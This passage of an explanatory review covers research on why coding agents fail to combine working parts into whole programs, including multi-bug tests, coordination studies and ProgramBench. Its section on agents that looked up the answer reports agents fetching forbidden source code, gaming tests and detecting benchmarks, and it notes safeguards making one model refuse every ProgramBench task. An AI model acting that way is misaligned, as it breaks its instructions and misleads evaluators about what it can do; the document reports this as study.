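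| What the agent received | Runs | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the bugs | One for all bugs | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| The lines to change | One for all bugs | 19.2% | 10.7% |
| The lines to change | One per bug | 39.2% | 31.3% |
| Bug reports | One for all bugs | 75.3% | 36.8% |
| Bug reports and the lines to change | One for all bugs | 78.1% | 43.8% |
| Bug reports and the lines to change | One per bug | 87.3% | 82.9% |

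Most of the difficulty was in finding out what was wrong. When GPT-5.6 Sol worked on all the bugs in a single run, bug reports raised its success rate from 4.8% to 75.3%. When it had both the reports and the bugs' locations, its success rate was about nine percentage points lower in a single run than in separate runs.

That loss is close to the seven points or more per bug that CodeWalk's results imply for the same model, although the two tests differ. SWE-sweep scores each bug separately and requires the repository's existing tests to keep passing. Its bugs are also farther apart. More than half share a file with another bug, but repairs in the same file are usually over 100 lines apart, so they are less likely to conflict.

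Agents sometimes lost repairs they had already made. In the runs where the agent knew nothing about the bugs, Lieret and colleagues found 28 repairs that passed their tests at some point but failed by the end. Separate runs avoid this problem but also give the agent more steps and time in total, so the gap between the two arrangements does not measure interference alone.

A model's score on separate tasks may be a poor guide to how well it handles them together. Given bug reports and the bugs' locations, GPT-5.6 Luna fixed 82.9% of the bugs in separate runs, about four percentage points less than GPT-5.6 Sol. When each model had to fix all the bugs in one run, Luna was 34 points behind Sol.

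## Why do parts that work alone fail together, and what helps?

Researchers have proposed several explanations. Parts may make assumptions that do not match, or an edit to one part may break another. A model may fail to keep the values that pass between functions straight, or may reason less about each task when it has several. One task may also interfere with another in the same conversation, or the model may have learned the parts without learning to combine them. For coding agents, which can run and revise their code, the most direct evidence concerns mismatched assumptions and conflicting edits, especially when separate agents write the parts. The largest improvement measured in 2026 came from giving one agent the whole task, along with tests of the combined program.

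### Mismatched contracts and colliding edits

The games website's search failed because one function produced a descending list and the other needed an ascending one. A mismatch can also arise later, when a change introduces a rule that other code does not follow. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, give the example of a program that keeps prices in a database. A version of it looks like this:

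```python
saved = {}

def get_price(item):
    if item not in saved:
        saved[item] = database[item]
    return saved[item]

def set_price(item, price):
    database[item] = price
    saved.pop(item, None)        # forget the old copy

def set_prices(new_prices):
    database.update(new_prices)
```

One agent speeds up `get_price` by saving a copy of each price it looks up, and makes `set_price` delete the old copy. Another agent, working from the original program without this change, adds `set_prices` to update many prices at once. Suppose someone looks up the price of a mug, and the program saves the result, 100. `set_prices` then lowers the price in the database to 80, but the next lookup still returns 100 because `set_prices` doesn't delete the saved copy. Each change works by itself, and Git, the standard tool for merging code, combines them without reporting a conflict.

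Xia and colleagues built 36 tasks around 12 functions from Django, a framework for building websites. In each task, a script renamed a function, added a required input or changed the type of its result while GPT-5.5 wrote code that relied on the old version. In 105 of 108 runs (97%), the merged program failed tests that each change passed alone. A short message describing the finished change prevented the failure in 82% of runs.

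The 97% figure does not show that such failures are common, because the tasks forced the model to rely on something that the script changed. The researchers also took 417 pairs of changes that Django's developers had accepted and had a model write the two changes in each pair separately. Only one of 834 runs showed any interference. But the developers had probably made these changes compatible during review, and the researchers had left out pairs that Git could not merge, which made up about 36% of the candidates in one batch.

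The first count was much higher, partly because of a grading error. The grading process ran only one task's tests on each separate change but both tasks' tests on the merged program. If one change alone broke the other task's tests, the failure appeared only after the merge and looked like interference between the changes.

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs of requests that developers might make independently. In a simplified example, one developer wants names sorted ignoring capitalization, and another wants an option for descending order. One agent writes `sorted(names, key=str.lower)` and the other writes `sorted(names, reverse=descending)`. Both edits replace the same line, so keeping only one loses the other feature. The correct line is `sorted(names, key=str.lower, reverse=descending)`.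 In other tasks, the requests do not conflict, but the agents have to agree on an interface, such as whether a lookup function returns a list or a dictionary.

A single agent using Claude Opus 4.8 met both requests in 62% of the conflicting tasks and 86% of the shared-interface tasks. Two agents working at the same time, unaware of each other, did so in only 16% and 57%. Across all the parallel arrangements, 58% of failures on conflicting tasks involved two pieces of code that each passed its own tests but failed in every merged version. On shared-interface tasks, 53% of failures came from code that merged cleanly but did not match in a name, a function's inputs or the form of the data. These tasks, too, were chosen to be hard to combine, so the rates do not show how often agents' code fails to work together in ordinary use.

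A single agent can also break its own work. In 40% of the chain errors that Jin and colleagues examined, the new repair broke something that had worked. In 25%, the bug remained but nothing else broke, and in 34% the agent produced no usable change.

An older idea for avoiding mismatches is to restrict a model to functions that the programmer supplies. Hajali and Budvytis (2023), in *Function-constrained Program Synthesis*, wrote 21 functions that copied common Python functions under new names, such as `get_length` for `len`, and told models to use only these. Accuracy on HumanEval fell from 85.4% to 73.9% for GPT-4 and from 71.3% to 65.8% for GPT-3.5. They did not mark a solution wrong merely for using a forbidden function, so the lower scores mean that the models wrote fewer correct programs.

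In the next step, when GPT-3.5's code failed the tests, GPT-4 wrote an extra helper function and GPT-3.5 tried again with it. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy to 73.1%, slightly above its score without restrictions, though some of the gain may have come from the extra attempt. Of eight problems that GPT-3.5 could solve only without the restriction, it solved all eight when a human expert wrote the helper functions, and four or five when models wrote them without seeing a correct solution. The choice of helper functions therefore mattered, and the models of 2023 did not reliably find the right ones.

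### Losing track of values

To predict what a program does when one function passes its result to another, a model must work out the first result correctly and carry it forward. In *Playing Psychic*, Fang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this with chains of two and three programs, using two reasoning models from early 2025 that could not run code. The table shows DeepSeek-R1's results, with the independence baseline for three programs calculated from its score on one.

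| Task | 1 program | 2 programs | 3 programs | Baseline for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in a missing block of code | 69.5% | 17.4% | 16.2% | 34% |
| Predict a program's output | 94.1% | 79.1% | 79.3% | 83% |
| Translate Java to C | 94.0% | 91.6% | 90.0% | 83% |
| Translate Python to C | 82.4% | 86.0% | 85.2% | 56% |
| Translate Java to Fortran | 58.4% | 52.8% | 48.0% | 20% |

The fall from 69.5% to 17.4% is far steeper than independent errors would produce. The researchers inspected some of the failures and concluded that the model often did not pass inputs and outputs correctly between functions. They also found reasoning that repeated the same sentence until it reached the length limit. They do not say how many failures each problem caused.

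The other rows cast doubt on the idea that the collapse comes from losing track of values. Predicting a program's output depends most directly on tracking values, yet accuracy fell by only 15 percentage points when a second program was added and no further with a third. Losing track of a value may not have mattered in some chains. In one of the researchers' examples, a function returns only "space" or "no", so a mistake about its exact input often doesn't change the result. Translation barely suffered, which fits the lost-values explanation, because a model can translate each function without knowing what value it will receive.

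The obvious remedy is to run the code, so that the agent can print the value one function passes to the next instead of working it out. He and colleagues found that, with data structures, models do much better when they can write and run a program than when they have to work out its result themselves. Losing track of these values therefore probably explains few failures in agents that can run the whole program on suitable inputs. It may matter more when the agent has to reason about every possible input, as when writing a contract for a proof.

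The researchers also trained a simple program to predict whether a model's answer would be wrong, based on the structure of its reasoning, such as how often it branched or backtracked. Retrying the answers it flagged consistently improved results, but only on the less complex tasks.

### Less reasoning for each task

A model may solve a task less reliably when the prompt contains other tasks, simply because it puts less effort into each. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, tested this with questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. For each model, they selected questions that it had answered correctly in all three attempts, then put several unrelated ones in one prompt without changing their wording.

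The researchers measured accuracy on each question separately, so independent errors would not lower it, however many questions the prompt contained. They also measured accuracy on single questions again in new runs, because a model might have been right three times by luck.

Accuracy fell on most of the question sets, and the models wrote less reasoning for each question. If T(1) is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model spends reasoning about a question on its own, and T(k) is the number it spends when the prompt contains k questions, then

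T(k) / T(1) ≈ k^m

The median value of m was −0.54 across models and question sets. With three questions in a prompt, each got about 55% as much reasoning as a question asked alone. With ten, each got about 29%, so all ten together got only about three times as much as one. Most responses used less than a quarter of the available length, so lack of space was not the reason.

A model cut its reasoning by about the same proportion on every question, but this lowered accuracy more on some than on others. Suppose one question normally gets 8,000 tokens of reasoning and needs at least 4,000, while another gets 1,000 and needs 200. With ten questions in the prompt, they get about 2,300 and 290 tokens, which is too few for the first but still enough for the second. Li and colleagues found that questions that normally got long reasoning lost the most accuracy, and that for a given model, the same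 questions tended to fail in prompts of different sizes.

Two experiments support the idea that a shorter chain of reasoning causes errors. When Li and colleagues cut reasoning short, accuracy fell in a similar pattern. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), researchers removed the last 64 tokens of a model's reasoning and had it write that part again with different material in the prompt, keeping the earlier reasoning identical. When the prompt included extra text or earlier turns of conversation, the model was more likely to stop reasoning and used fewer words associated with checking its work.

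The effect seems much weaker in Claude Opus 5, the strongest model tested. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, its accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points with ten questions per prompt, counting only questions it had answered correctly in all three tries. On the whole set, with six questions per prompt, it lost only 0.9 points, from 89.5% to 88.7%, while the smallest of the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning lost 25.5 points. Opus 5's output per question fell by 18%, whereas the median formula predicts a 62% cut in reasoning.

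Training also affects how much accuracy a model loses when its reasoning is shorter. Li and colleagues compared a small open model, OLMo 3 7B, at three stages of training. Its reasoning shortened to a similar degree at each stage, but accuracy fell much less after the final stage, which used reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for correct answers).

As a remedy, the researchers tested grouping questions by how much worse the model answered them when they were asked alongside others. They asked fragile questions alone or in small groups, and robust ones in large groups. On average, this used 43% fewer tokens than asking every question separately, with no loss of accuracy. It worked less well when they had to predict which questions were fragile. For Claude Opus 5, using the predictions saved almost no tokens and lowered accuracy by 2 points.

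None of these tasks involved code, and the questions did not depend on each other. A coding agent also differs in that a failing test can prompt it to reconsider its work. This feedback should limit the damage from reasoning too little about one part, if a test covers that part. Li and colleagues recommend that agents hand difficult steps to subagents (separate copies of the model that each start with an empty conversation), but they did not test this.

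### Interference within one context

A model's context is all the text available to it while it writes, including the request, the conversation so far and its own output. In *Compositional Hardness of Code in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Rothberg and colleagues (2024) argue that solving two problems in one context is harder than solving each in a separate context. They measure difficulty by generation complexity, the average number of attempts a model needs to get one correct solution. It equals 1 divided by the chance that a single attempt is correct.

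For example, if a model solves one problem in half of its attempts and another in a quarter, their generation complexities are 2 and 4. If it writes each solution in a separate context and a programmer joins the two, both are correct one time in eight, so a working pair takes 8 attempts on average. If the model needs 20 attempts when it writes both solutions in one context, the shared context has made the task 2.5 times as hard.

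Wolf and colleagues attribute the extra difficulty to noise. A model writes one token at a time, giving each possible next token a score, and text about the other problem shifts these scores slightly. They assume that the shifts favor right and wrong tokens equally on average. Even so, the noise makes errors more likely, because the probability of an already likely token can fall further than it can rise. Suppose the right token has a 90% chance at each of two steps, so the model gets both right 81% of the time. If noise raises the scores of wrong tokens by 1 at one step and lowers them by 1 at the other, the chances become about 77% and 96%, and the model gets both right about 74% of the time. After ten such pairs of steps, the chance of an entirely correct program is about 39% of what it would have been without the noise.

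The losses multiply with each step, so the researchers derive a bound that grows exponentially with length. Under their assumptions, for sufficiently long solutions,

N(both) ≥ N(first) × N(second) × e^(Δ(L₁ + L₂)/4)

Here N is generation complexity, L₁ and L₂ are the lengths in tokens of the shortest correct solutions, and Δ measures how much the noise lowers the chance of the right token.

In a test of the theory, Llama 3 8B, a small model, had to solve pairs of unrelated problems. With pairs from HumanEval, solving both problems in one context usually took about twice as many attempts as solving each in its own context, and sometimes ten times as many. With pairs of competition problems, it usually took at least five times as many, and sometimes 20. The 70-billion-parameter version of the model did much better on pairs of competition problems, but with four at once it usually needed more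 than five to ten times as many attempts as with separate contexts.

These results support the claim that a shared context can hurt, but not the predicted rate of exponential growth. The researchers estimated from textbook solutions that the chance of success falls by a factor of about 2.7 for every 20 tokens. At that rate, solutions totalling 300 tokens would need about three million times as many attempts in one context, but the researchers found a factor of only 5 to 20 when the model wrote its own solutions. They acknowledge that the estimate from textbook solutions is less reliable.

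Their test also leaves out the main advantage of a shared context, because the problems in each pair were unrelated and seeing one could not help with the other. In a real program, the code for one function shows what names and data formats the next should use. The birthday functions in the 2022 Copilot study had to use the same order for day and month, and writing them in separate contexts would have made that less likely unless someone had specified the order.

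Splitting a program into parts has another advantage if each part has its own tests, because the model can keep the parts that pass and rewrite only those that fail. In the earlier example, it would need 2 + 4 = 6 attempts on average instead of 2 × 4 = 8. With ten parts that each succeed half the time, it would need 20 attempts instead of 1,024. However, these calculations assume that parts which pass their own tests also work together.

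Some agent systems now keep the context for each task separate. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes a main agent that divides its work into small tasks and gives each to a new subagent, so that mistakes and irrelevant details from earlier tasks stay out of the subagent's context. *CodeDelegator* (2026) combines a long-lived planning agent with short-lived coding agents that each receive a structured specification.

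Most of the evidence that earlier conversation harms performance comes from weaker models. In 48 tasks described in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o mini succeeded 90% of the time when researchers removed its earlier replies from the conversation and 69% when they left them in. Mistral 7B's success rate fell from 35% to 6% when its replies were left in, and it tended to keep asking for more information instead of answering.

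Newer coding agents do not show the same pattern. In experiments by Jin and colleagues, keeping the conversation from one bug to the next made almost no difference on average, but shortening it while the agent worked on a bug made results worse. On the third bug in a chain, agents that built on their own repairs succeeded 27.7% of the time when they kept the full record of their work on that bug, 20.6% when they replaced older parts with a summary, and 17.5% when subagents viewed and edited the files for them. The last comparison is not entirely fair because the subagent that edited the files was typically a smaller model. Still, these results suggest that today's coding agents may be hurt more by missing information than by distracting information.

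### Learning the parts without learning to combine them

Models might also combine functions poorly because they learn each combination almost from scratch during training. *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms* (Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) tested this by training small LLaMA-type models on invented puzzles.

In one puzzle, the model gets a list such as `ab xy ab4fq wv7ql`. It starts at `ab` and writes the word to its right, `xy`. Next it finds `ab4fq`, which begins with the last two letters of `ab`, and writes the word to its right, `wv7ql`. It continues until there is no match. The researchers also trained the model on the separate skills, including copying a list, reversing it and following a chain of matching words.

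The model learned every separate skill but needed about a million examples to learn the full puzzle, roughly ten times as many as all the skills together required. Practice on those skills hardly reduced the number of examples it needed for the puzzle, which suggests that it did not reuse what it had learned. Results were similar on three other tasks, including multiplying long numbers.

These models had at most 150 million parameters and were trained only on the puzzles, so the experiment is weak evidence about models trained on vast amounts of code. But GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, large models of the time, never solved the puzzle by reasoning alone, even with eight worked examples and a description of the method. A newer model, o1-preview, reached 70% accuracy with such a description.

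When GPT-4 could write and run programs, it solved the puzzles 19% of the time. In the 20 answers that the researchers examined closely, its programs always ran, but 65% of the answers were wrong. The prompt contained a solved example, but GPT-4 never tested its program on that example. The ability to run tests therefore helps an agent little if the agent does not run them.

If models are slow to learn to combine functions, training on combined tasks should help. Fang and colleagues, who built CodeWalk, had the small model Qwen3.5-9B attempt such tasks, trained it on its successful runs, and then tested it on tasks it had not seen.

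| Training tasks | 1 bug | 2 bugs | 3 bugs | 1 pair of methods | 2 pairs | 3 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 18.3% | 7.4% | 76.6% | 68.0% | 38.9% |
| Single tasks | 63.4% | 42.7% | 8.7% | 93.1% | 86.9% | 53.8% |
| Single and double tasks | 65.0% | 46.3% | 11.5% | 96.2% | 88.9% | 54.6% |
| Single, double and triple tasks | 66.9% | 52.4% | 12.5% | 96.4% | 89.5% | 56.3% |

With the full training, success on three bugs rose from 7.4% to 12.5%, and accuracy in judging whether chains of three methods are equivalent rose from 38.9% to 56.3%. Training on single tasks alone produced most of the gain in judging equivalence, bringing accuracy to 53.8%, but it brought success on three bugs only to 8.7%. The combined tasks therefore seem to have mattered more for the bugs, though the extra training data they provided may itself have helped.

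The model improved far more at fixing two bugs together than at fixing three. After the full training, its success on single bugs implies a baseline of 45% for two bugs, and it reached 52.4%. For three bugs, the baseline rose from 9% to 30%, but actual success rose only to 12.5%. The gap between the baseline and actual success on three bugs therefore grew, because the model improved much more on single bugs than on groups of three. Training on combined tasks is a promising remedy, but this experiment does not show that it closes the gap, and it provides little evidence about much larger models.

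### Splitting the work and testing the result

Decomposition means dividing a task into parts and working on each separately. It can reduce distraction and allow more reasoning about each part, but it makes the parts harder to keep consistent. Mediratta and colleagues compared several ways of dividing the work. All the agents in the table used Claude Opus 4.8 and could run code.

| Arrangement | Conflicting requests | Shared interface |
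|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| One agent that gives each request to a subagent | 58% | 77% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents at once, exchanging messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two agents at once, exchanging messages and knowing both requests | 56% | 83% |
| Two agents at once, each with its own tests | 38% | not tested |
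| One agent with both requests and the tests | 98% | 100% |

Dividing the work did not raise success in any of these arrangements. Delegation to subagents succeeded nearly as often as a single agent but used 58% more tokens on the conflicting requests, with each kind of token weighted by price. Across six combinations of open models and agent software, delegation used fewer tokens but lowered average success from 60% to 46% on conflicting requests and from 72% to 59% on shared interfaces.

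An earlier test supports the same conclusion. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave two agents one feature each to add to the same program. Agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent that wrote both features. Messages between the agents reduced merge conflicts but did not raise the success rate.

In both studies, agents that could talk to each other still failed to coordinate. Khatua and colleagues found that messages were often vague or late, and that agents did not do what they had said they would. In the tests by Mediratta and colleagues, agents sometimes agreed on a correct design and still failed. For example, one might change the style of quotation marks in code that the other was editing, or each might leave the merging to the other. The accurate message that worked so well in the study by Xia and colleagues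 described a finished change, but agents working at the same time do not yet have a finished change to describe.

Having agents work in turn avoids much of this trouble, since the second agent can see the first one's code. But on conflicting requests, the second agent overwrote the first one's work in 23% of hand-offs. When it did, the code met the first request only 37% of the time, compared with 73% otherwise. Showing agents the history of earlier edits raised overwriting from 15% to 30% of hand-offs across both kinds of task. The agents often seem to have treated the other agent's change as a failed attempt at their own task.

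Working on parts separately is more effective when the parts are largely independent. In the experiment by Lieret and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol fixed more bugs in separate runs than in one run, and most of those repairs were far enough apart in the code that there was little need to coordinate them. The two studies' results are compatible if separate contexts help with independent parts but hurt with parts that share an interface or lines of code.

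Tests made a much larger difference than any division of labor. With tests, a single agent met both requests in 98% to 100% of tasks, and used 26% fewer tokens on conflicting requests and 46% fewer on shared interfaces. Two agents that each had only their own tests reached 38% on the conflicting requests, because code that passes each agent's tests can still fail when merged.

Part of this gain comes from information in the tests about details that the requests left open. When the single agent worked without the tests, 92% of its failures involved code that differed from what the tests required, for example in a function's inputs or the location of the new code. The same tests also determined whether the agent had succeeded. A developer who asks for a new feature usually has no such complete set of tests, so 98% is an upper limit on what test feedback can achieve rather than a typical result.

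## Can AI agents now build whole programs?

Agents can now build some whole programs, although a program an agent writes alone usually still gets some details wrong. The main evidence comes from ProgramBench, a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs without seeing the code. When it appeared in May 2026, none of the nine models tested fully rebuilt any of its 200 programs. A newer model fully rebuilt one within a week, and scores have risen since. Engineers have also used agents to rewrite programs of hundreds of thousands of lines, but they supplied the original code and directed the work.

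### How ProgramBench works

Most earlier tests of coding agents start from a codebase in which someone has already chosen the functions and how they fit together. John Yang, who led the work on ProgramBench, told the podcast BenchTalks that models had become very good at changing such codebases, so the question now was whether they could put together a large application. One inspiration for ProgramBench was a C compiler that Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had built with a team of Claude agents.

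*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can rebuild 200 open-source programs, including the video tool FFmpeg, the database SQLite and the PHP interpreter. For each program, the agent receives the documentation and a compiled copy that it can run but not read. It has to write source code, in any language, that behaves the same way. For example, to rebuild jq, which extracts data from JSON files, an agent can run the original on a small file, see what it prints, and write code that prints the same. The agent has no internet access and can take up to 1,000 steps and six hours.

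The original programs range from 212 to 2.7 million lines of code, with a median of 8,635. Yang and colleagues think a typical task could take a person or a team days, weeks or even months, but they did not test this.

Hidden tests run the finished program and compare its behavior with the original's. Another agent, which could read the original source code, wrote these tests. The researchers discarded any test that the original failed or that a dummy program passed, which left a median of 770 per program. On average, the tests ran about 80% of a program's lines. An agent can find any test's expected result by running the original on the same input, so vague instructions are less of a problem here than in many earlier benchmarks.

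The agent still has to think of the right inputs to try. The data company Vetto, which released a reworked set of 50 tasks, notes in *ProgramBench Vetted* that the documentation gives only part of the specification. The four agents that Yang and colleagues examined most closely spent 23% to 34% of their actions investigating the original program. A low score can therefore mean that an agent did not discover what the program does, or that it did but failed to write code that does the same.

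### Results in May 2026

None of the nine models passed every test for any program. Yang and colleagues also counted the programs for which each model passed at least 95% of the tests. The table leaves out the four smaller models, which never reached 95%.

| Model | Programs with at least 95% of tests passed | Model calls per program | Cost per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.0% | 93 | $3.81 |
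| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.5% | 260 | $11.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 475 | $27.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 94 | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 16 | $0.33 |

The limits on time and steps had little effect on these results, since the agents stopped on their own in 98% of runs. GPT-5.4 usually wrote nearly all its code in a single step, and in 39.5% of its runs it never changed a file after creating it. Its score of zero is therefore weak evidence of what the model could do if it tested and revised its work. But persistence alone was not enough. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made five times as many calls as Claude Opus 4.7 and cost seven times as much, yet did worse.

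Roughly the same programs were hard for all the models. They did best on small utilities, such as the file browser nnn, and worst on large systems such as FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter.

The source code of all 200 programs is public, so models may have seen it in training. Yang and colleagues tested whether the models relied on memory by requiring them to use a different programming language from the original. Scores fell for the two Claude Opus models, rose by 4.2% for each of the three GPT models and hardly changed for the rest. If the models had mostly been copying remembered code, all their scores should have fallen, although a model could also translate code it remembered.

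### The code that agents wrote

Yang and colleagues compared the agents' code with the originals in the 207 runs that passed at least 75% of the tests. The agents' programs had a median of 1,173 lines in three files, while the originals had 3,068 lines in 15 files. For the four models whose functions the researchers examined, the programs had only 10% to 29% as many functions as the originals, and the average function was 8% to 62% longer.

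Part of the difference in length is unrelated to design. A program that fails a quarter of its tests may lack whole features, which would make it shorter. The agents also chose Python more often than any other language, while nearly all the originals are written in Rust, Go, C or C++, which usually need more lines for the same job.

The small number of functions matters more for composition. A program with few functions has few places where one function's output can violate another's contract, so an agent may avoid some mismatches by writing long functions. But long functions are harder to test in isolation and harder to change safely later. ProgramBench doesn't measure how easy the code is to test or change, whether a maintainer would accept it, or how much time and memory it uses.

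### Agents that looked up the answer

Agents in the main experiment had no internet access because, in trials where they did, some agents looked for the original source code even though the instructions forbade it. They either identified the program, often from its help text, and downloaded its code from GitHub, or installed the program through a package manager, a tool for downloading software, and read the source code that came with it.

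To measure how common this was, the researchers gave four models internet access and had nine AI judges read the record of each run. They counted a run as cheating if at least five judges flagged it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cheated on 36% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 on 21%, Gemini 3 Flash on 20% and GPT-5 mini on 1%.

These rates are uncertain because the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of the tasks for the three models that cheated most. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the source code of libraries that the original program used, but not the program's own code. Five judges called this cheating and four did not. A programmer would normally be free to read a library's code, so the case shows how hard it is to define cheating. Cloning the original program's repository is much more clearly cheating.

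Snorkel AI (2026) notes that the ProgramBench team later reported agents gaming the test even without internet access. On Snorkel AI's own coding benchmark, Senior SWE-Bench, Claude Fable 5 showed signs of recognizing that it was being run on a benchmark in 49% of runs, compared with 16.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2% for GPT-5.5. Runs with these signs also tended to include attempts to find an existing solution. Anyone relying on a high ProgramBench score therefore needs to check how the agent obtained it, particularly for recent models.

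### Almost rebuilt and fully rebuilt

A program that passes 95% of its tests can still have many faults. At that threshold, a program with the median 770 tests can fail up to 38, and the program with the most tests (14,645) can fail up to 732.

Passing every test is much harder than passing most of them. If a rebuilt program had an independent 99% chance of passing each of 770 tests, it would fail about eight on average and have about a 1 in 2,300 chance (0.99^770) of passing them all. To have an even chance of passing them all, it would need about a 99.91% chance of passing each one.

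The share of tests passed is only a rough guide to how much work remains, because many tests run the same code and so are not independent. Thirty-eight failures might come from one wrongly worded error message, which a programmer could correct in a minute, or from 38 separate mistakes. Vetto says it tried to fix duplicated tests in its version of the benchmark, since duplicates give some behaviors more weight than others. Yang and colleagues warn that even one failed test can point to a fundamental flaw.

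Scores at both levels soon rose. On May 11, 2026, the official leaderboard (ProgramBench, 2026) listed GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting with one program fully rebuilt (0.5%) and 27 programs at the 95% level (13.5%). Claude Opus 4.7 had none and six. *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* (Lieret, 2026) reports that the model solved that program at two reasoning settings, once in C and once in Python. The two solutions suggest that the model did not depend on one memorized version.

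Results on the separate leaderboard run by the company Vals AI are not directly comparable with the official ones. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists a score of 7.0% for that model, apparently on ProgramBench, with a standard error of 1.81 percentage points. This ranks third among 66 models. Fourteen successes in 200 tasks would produce that score and standard error. The score probably counts only fully rebuilt programs, since GPT-5.5 had already reached the 95% level on nearly twice as many programs in May.

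A score published for Claude Fable 5 could understate what the model can do, because Anthropic's safeguards made it refuse some requests or pass them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, this happened on 100% of ProgramBench tasks, perhaps because the instructions describe the work as reverse engineering, which attackers also do. The same caution applies to later versions if they have similar safeguards.

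### Writing the specification first

Agents might do better if they worked out what a program does before writing any code. *SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on all 200 programs. One agent runs the original program with many inputs and writes a specification that covers its options, output formats, error messages and unusual cases. A second agent, which uses the same model but starts with an empty conversation, writes the program from the specification. It can still run the original if something is unclear.

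Two failures of ordinary agents show why this could help. Both involve gomplate, a program that fills in templates with data and has a large library of functions. In one, an agent using GPT-5.5 listed all the groups of functions early in its run but never mentioned six of them again. It left those six out of the final program, which failed 126 tests as a result.

The other agent, which used the smaller model Qwen3.6-35B, read in the documentation that the function `Seq` takes whole numbers and returns a list of whole numbers. More than 50 turns later, it instead wrote a version that accepted and returned values of any type. It reworked the surrounding code five times without rereading the documentation, and the program failed 25 of the 43 tests that involved `Seq`.

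A separate specification raised the average share of tests passed for every model, but it also made each run more expensive.

| Model | Tests passed, ordinary agent | Tests passed, specification first | Cost, ordinary agent | Cost, specification first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59.0% | 65.1% | $2.54 | $5.85 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39.1% | 41.8% | $0.35 | $0.53 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.7% | 40.8% | $2.56 | $3.79 |
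| Qwen3.6-35B | 27.5% | 31.4% | $2.03 | $3.17 |

With GPT-5.5, the number of programs at the 95% level rose from three to 13. The average score rose most on the programs labeled hard in the benchmark, where GPT-5.5 went from 30.8% to 40.0% of tests passed. The layout of the specification seems to matter less than having one. On 50 tasks with GPT-5.4 mini, three layouts all raised the score, and their scores differed by less than two percentage points.

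Some of the improvement may come from the extra computation. Chen and colleagues argue that a larger budget would not have helped the ordinary agents, because they always stopped before reaching their limits. But an agent that stops early might still do better if it reasoned for longer at each step. With a specification, GPT-5.5 reached the 95% level on 6.5% of programs in this experiment, using its "high" reasoning setting. On the official leaderboard, it reached that level on 13.5% of programs at its highest setting, without a separate specification. The two figures come from different runs, but they suggest that more reasoning can help at least as much as a specification. A fairer test would have given the ordinary agent the same $5.85 budget.

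The researchers also examined 50 failed tests. In 40% of them, the specification left out the tested behavior, described it wrongly or was too vague. Another 8% failed because of problems in the test environment. In the remaining 52%, the specification was correct and complete, but the program did not follow it.

Some of this last group were clearly failures to fit parts together. In one kind, the program's help text listed a command, but the code that passes commands to the right function rejected it. In another, the program read an option the user had set but never applied it.

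### The large rewrites of 2026

Engineers have used agents on programs far larger than most of those in ProgramBench. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner described how Claude, supervised by one engineer, moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. The original had about 535,000 lines. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer led most of the work, backed by a team. The engineer estimated that the AI cost about $120,000 and that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

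These projects had advantages that agents don't get in ProgramBench. The engineers had the old source code, where earlier programmers had already divided the work into functions and decided what each should accept and return. An agent translating such a program can keep those decisions instead of making its own. Any tests that check the old program from the outside can also check the new one, and in the coordination experiments with Claude Opus 4.8, tests of the combined program helped more than anything else. An engineer also directed the agents and watched for mistakes.

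Cost is another difference. GitHub's bill, excluding the engineers' salaries, was more than 30,000 times the average cost of running Claude Opus 4.7 on a ProgramBench task, while the finished program was only about 90 times as long as the median original program. ProgramBench measures what an agent achieves in one cheap attempt with nobody telling it to continue, so its scores probably understate what the same model could do in a well-funded project.

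Both rewrites succeeded, however, and companies have less reason to publish their failures. The two rewrites therefore do not show how often such projects fail, nor do they show which of the advantages mattered most. Vals AI now runs a benchmark for this kind of work, called Code Migration, which measures whether models can reimplement working programs in another language (*The Public Standard for Real-World AI Benchmarks*, 2026). Controlled tests like this could show how much access to the old code helps.

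The Bun rewrite also went too fast for the supervising engineer to have relied mainly on reading every line. If the Rust version is about as long as the original, the agents produced nearly 49,000 lines a day. To read all of it, one engineer working eight hours a day would have had to get through about 100 lines a minute.

### Which form of the claim still holds

Language models can now combine functions into a working program. GPT-5.5 fully rebuilt one program in May and came close on many others. Even its less successful attempts are evidence of this ability, because each ProgramBench test runs the whole program and passes only if all the parts it uses work together. Without a separate specification, GPT-5.5 passed 59% of the tests on an average program.

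An agent that works alone on a program of several thousand lines still usually fails to get every part right. ProgramBench cannot show how much of this comes from combining the parts, because it does not score them separately, so we can't calculate how often the whole program would work if the parts failed independently. The controlled tests with several bugs or several proofs do show an effect from combining, at least for the models and tools they used.

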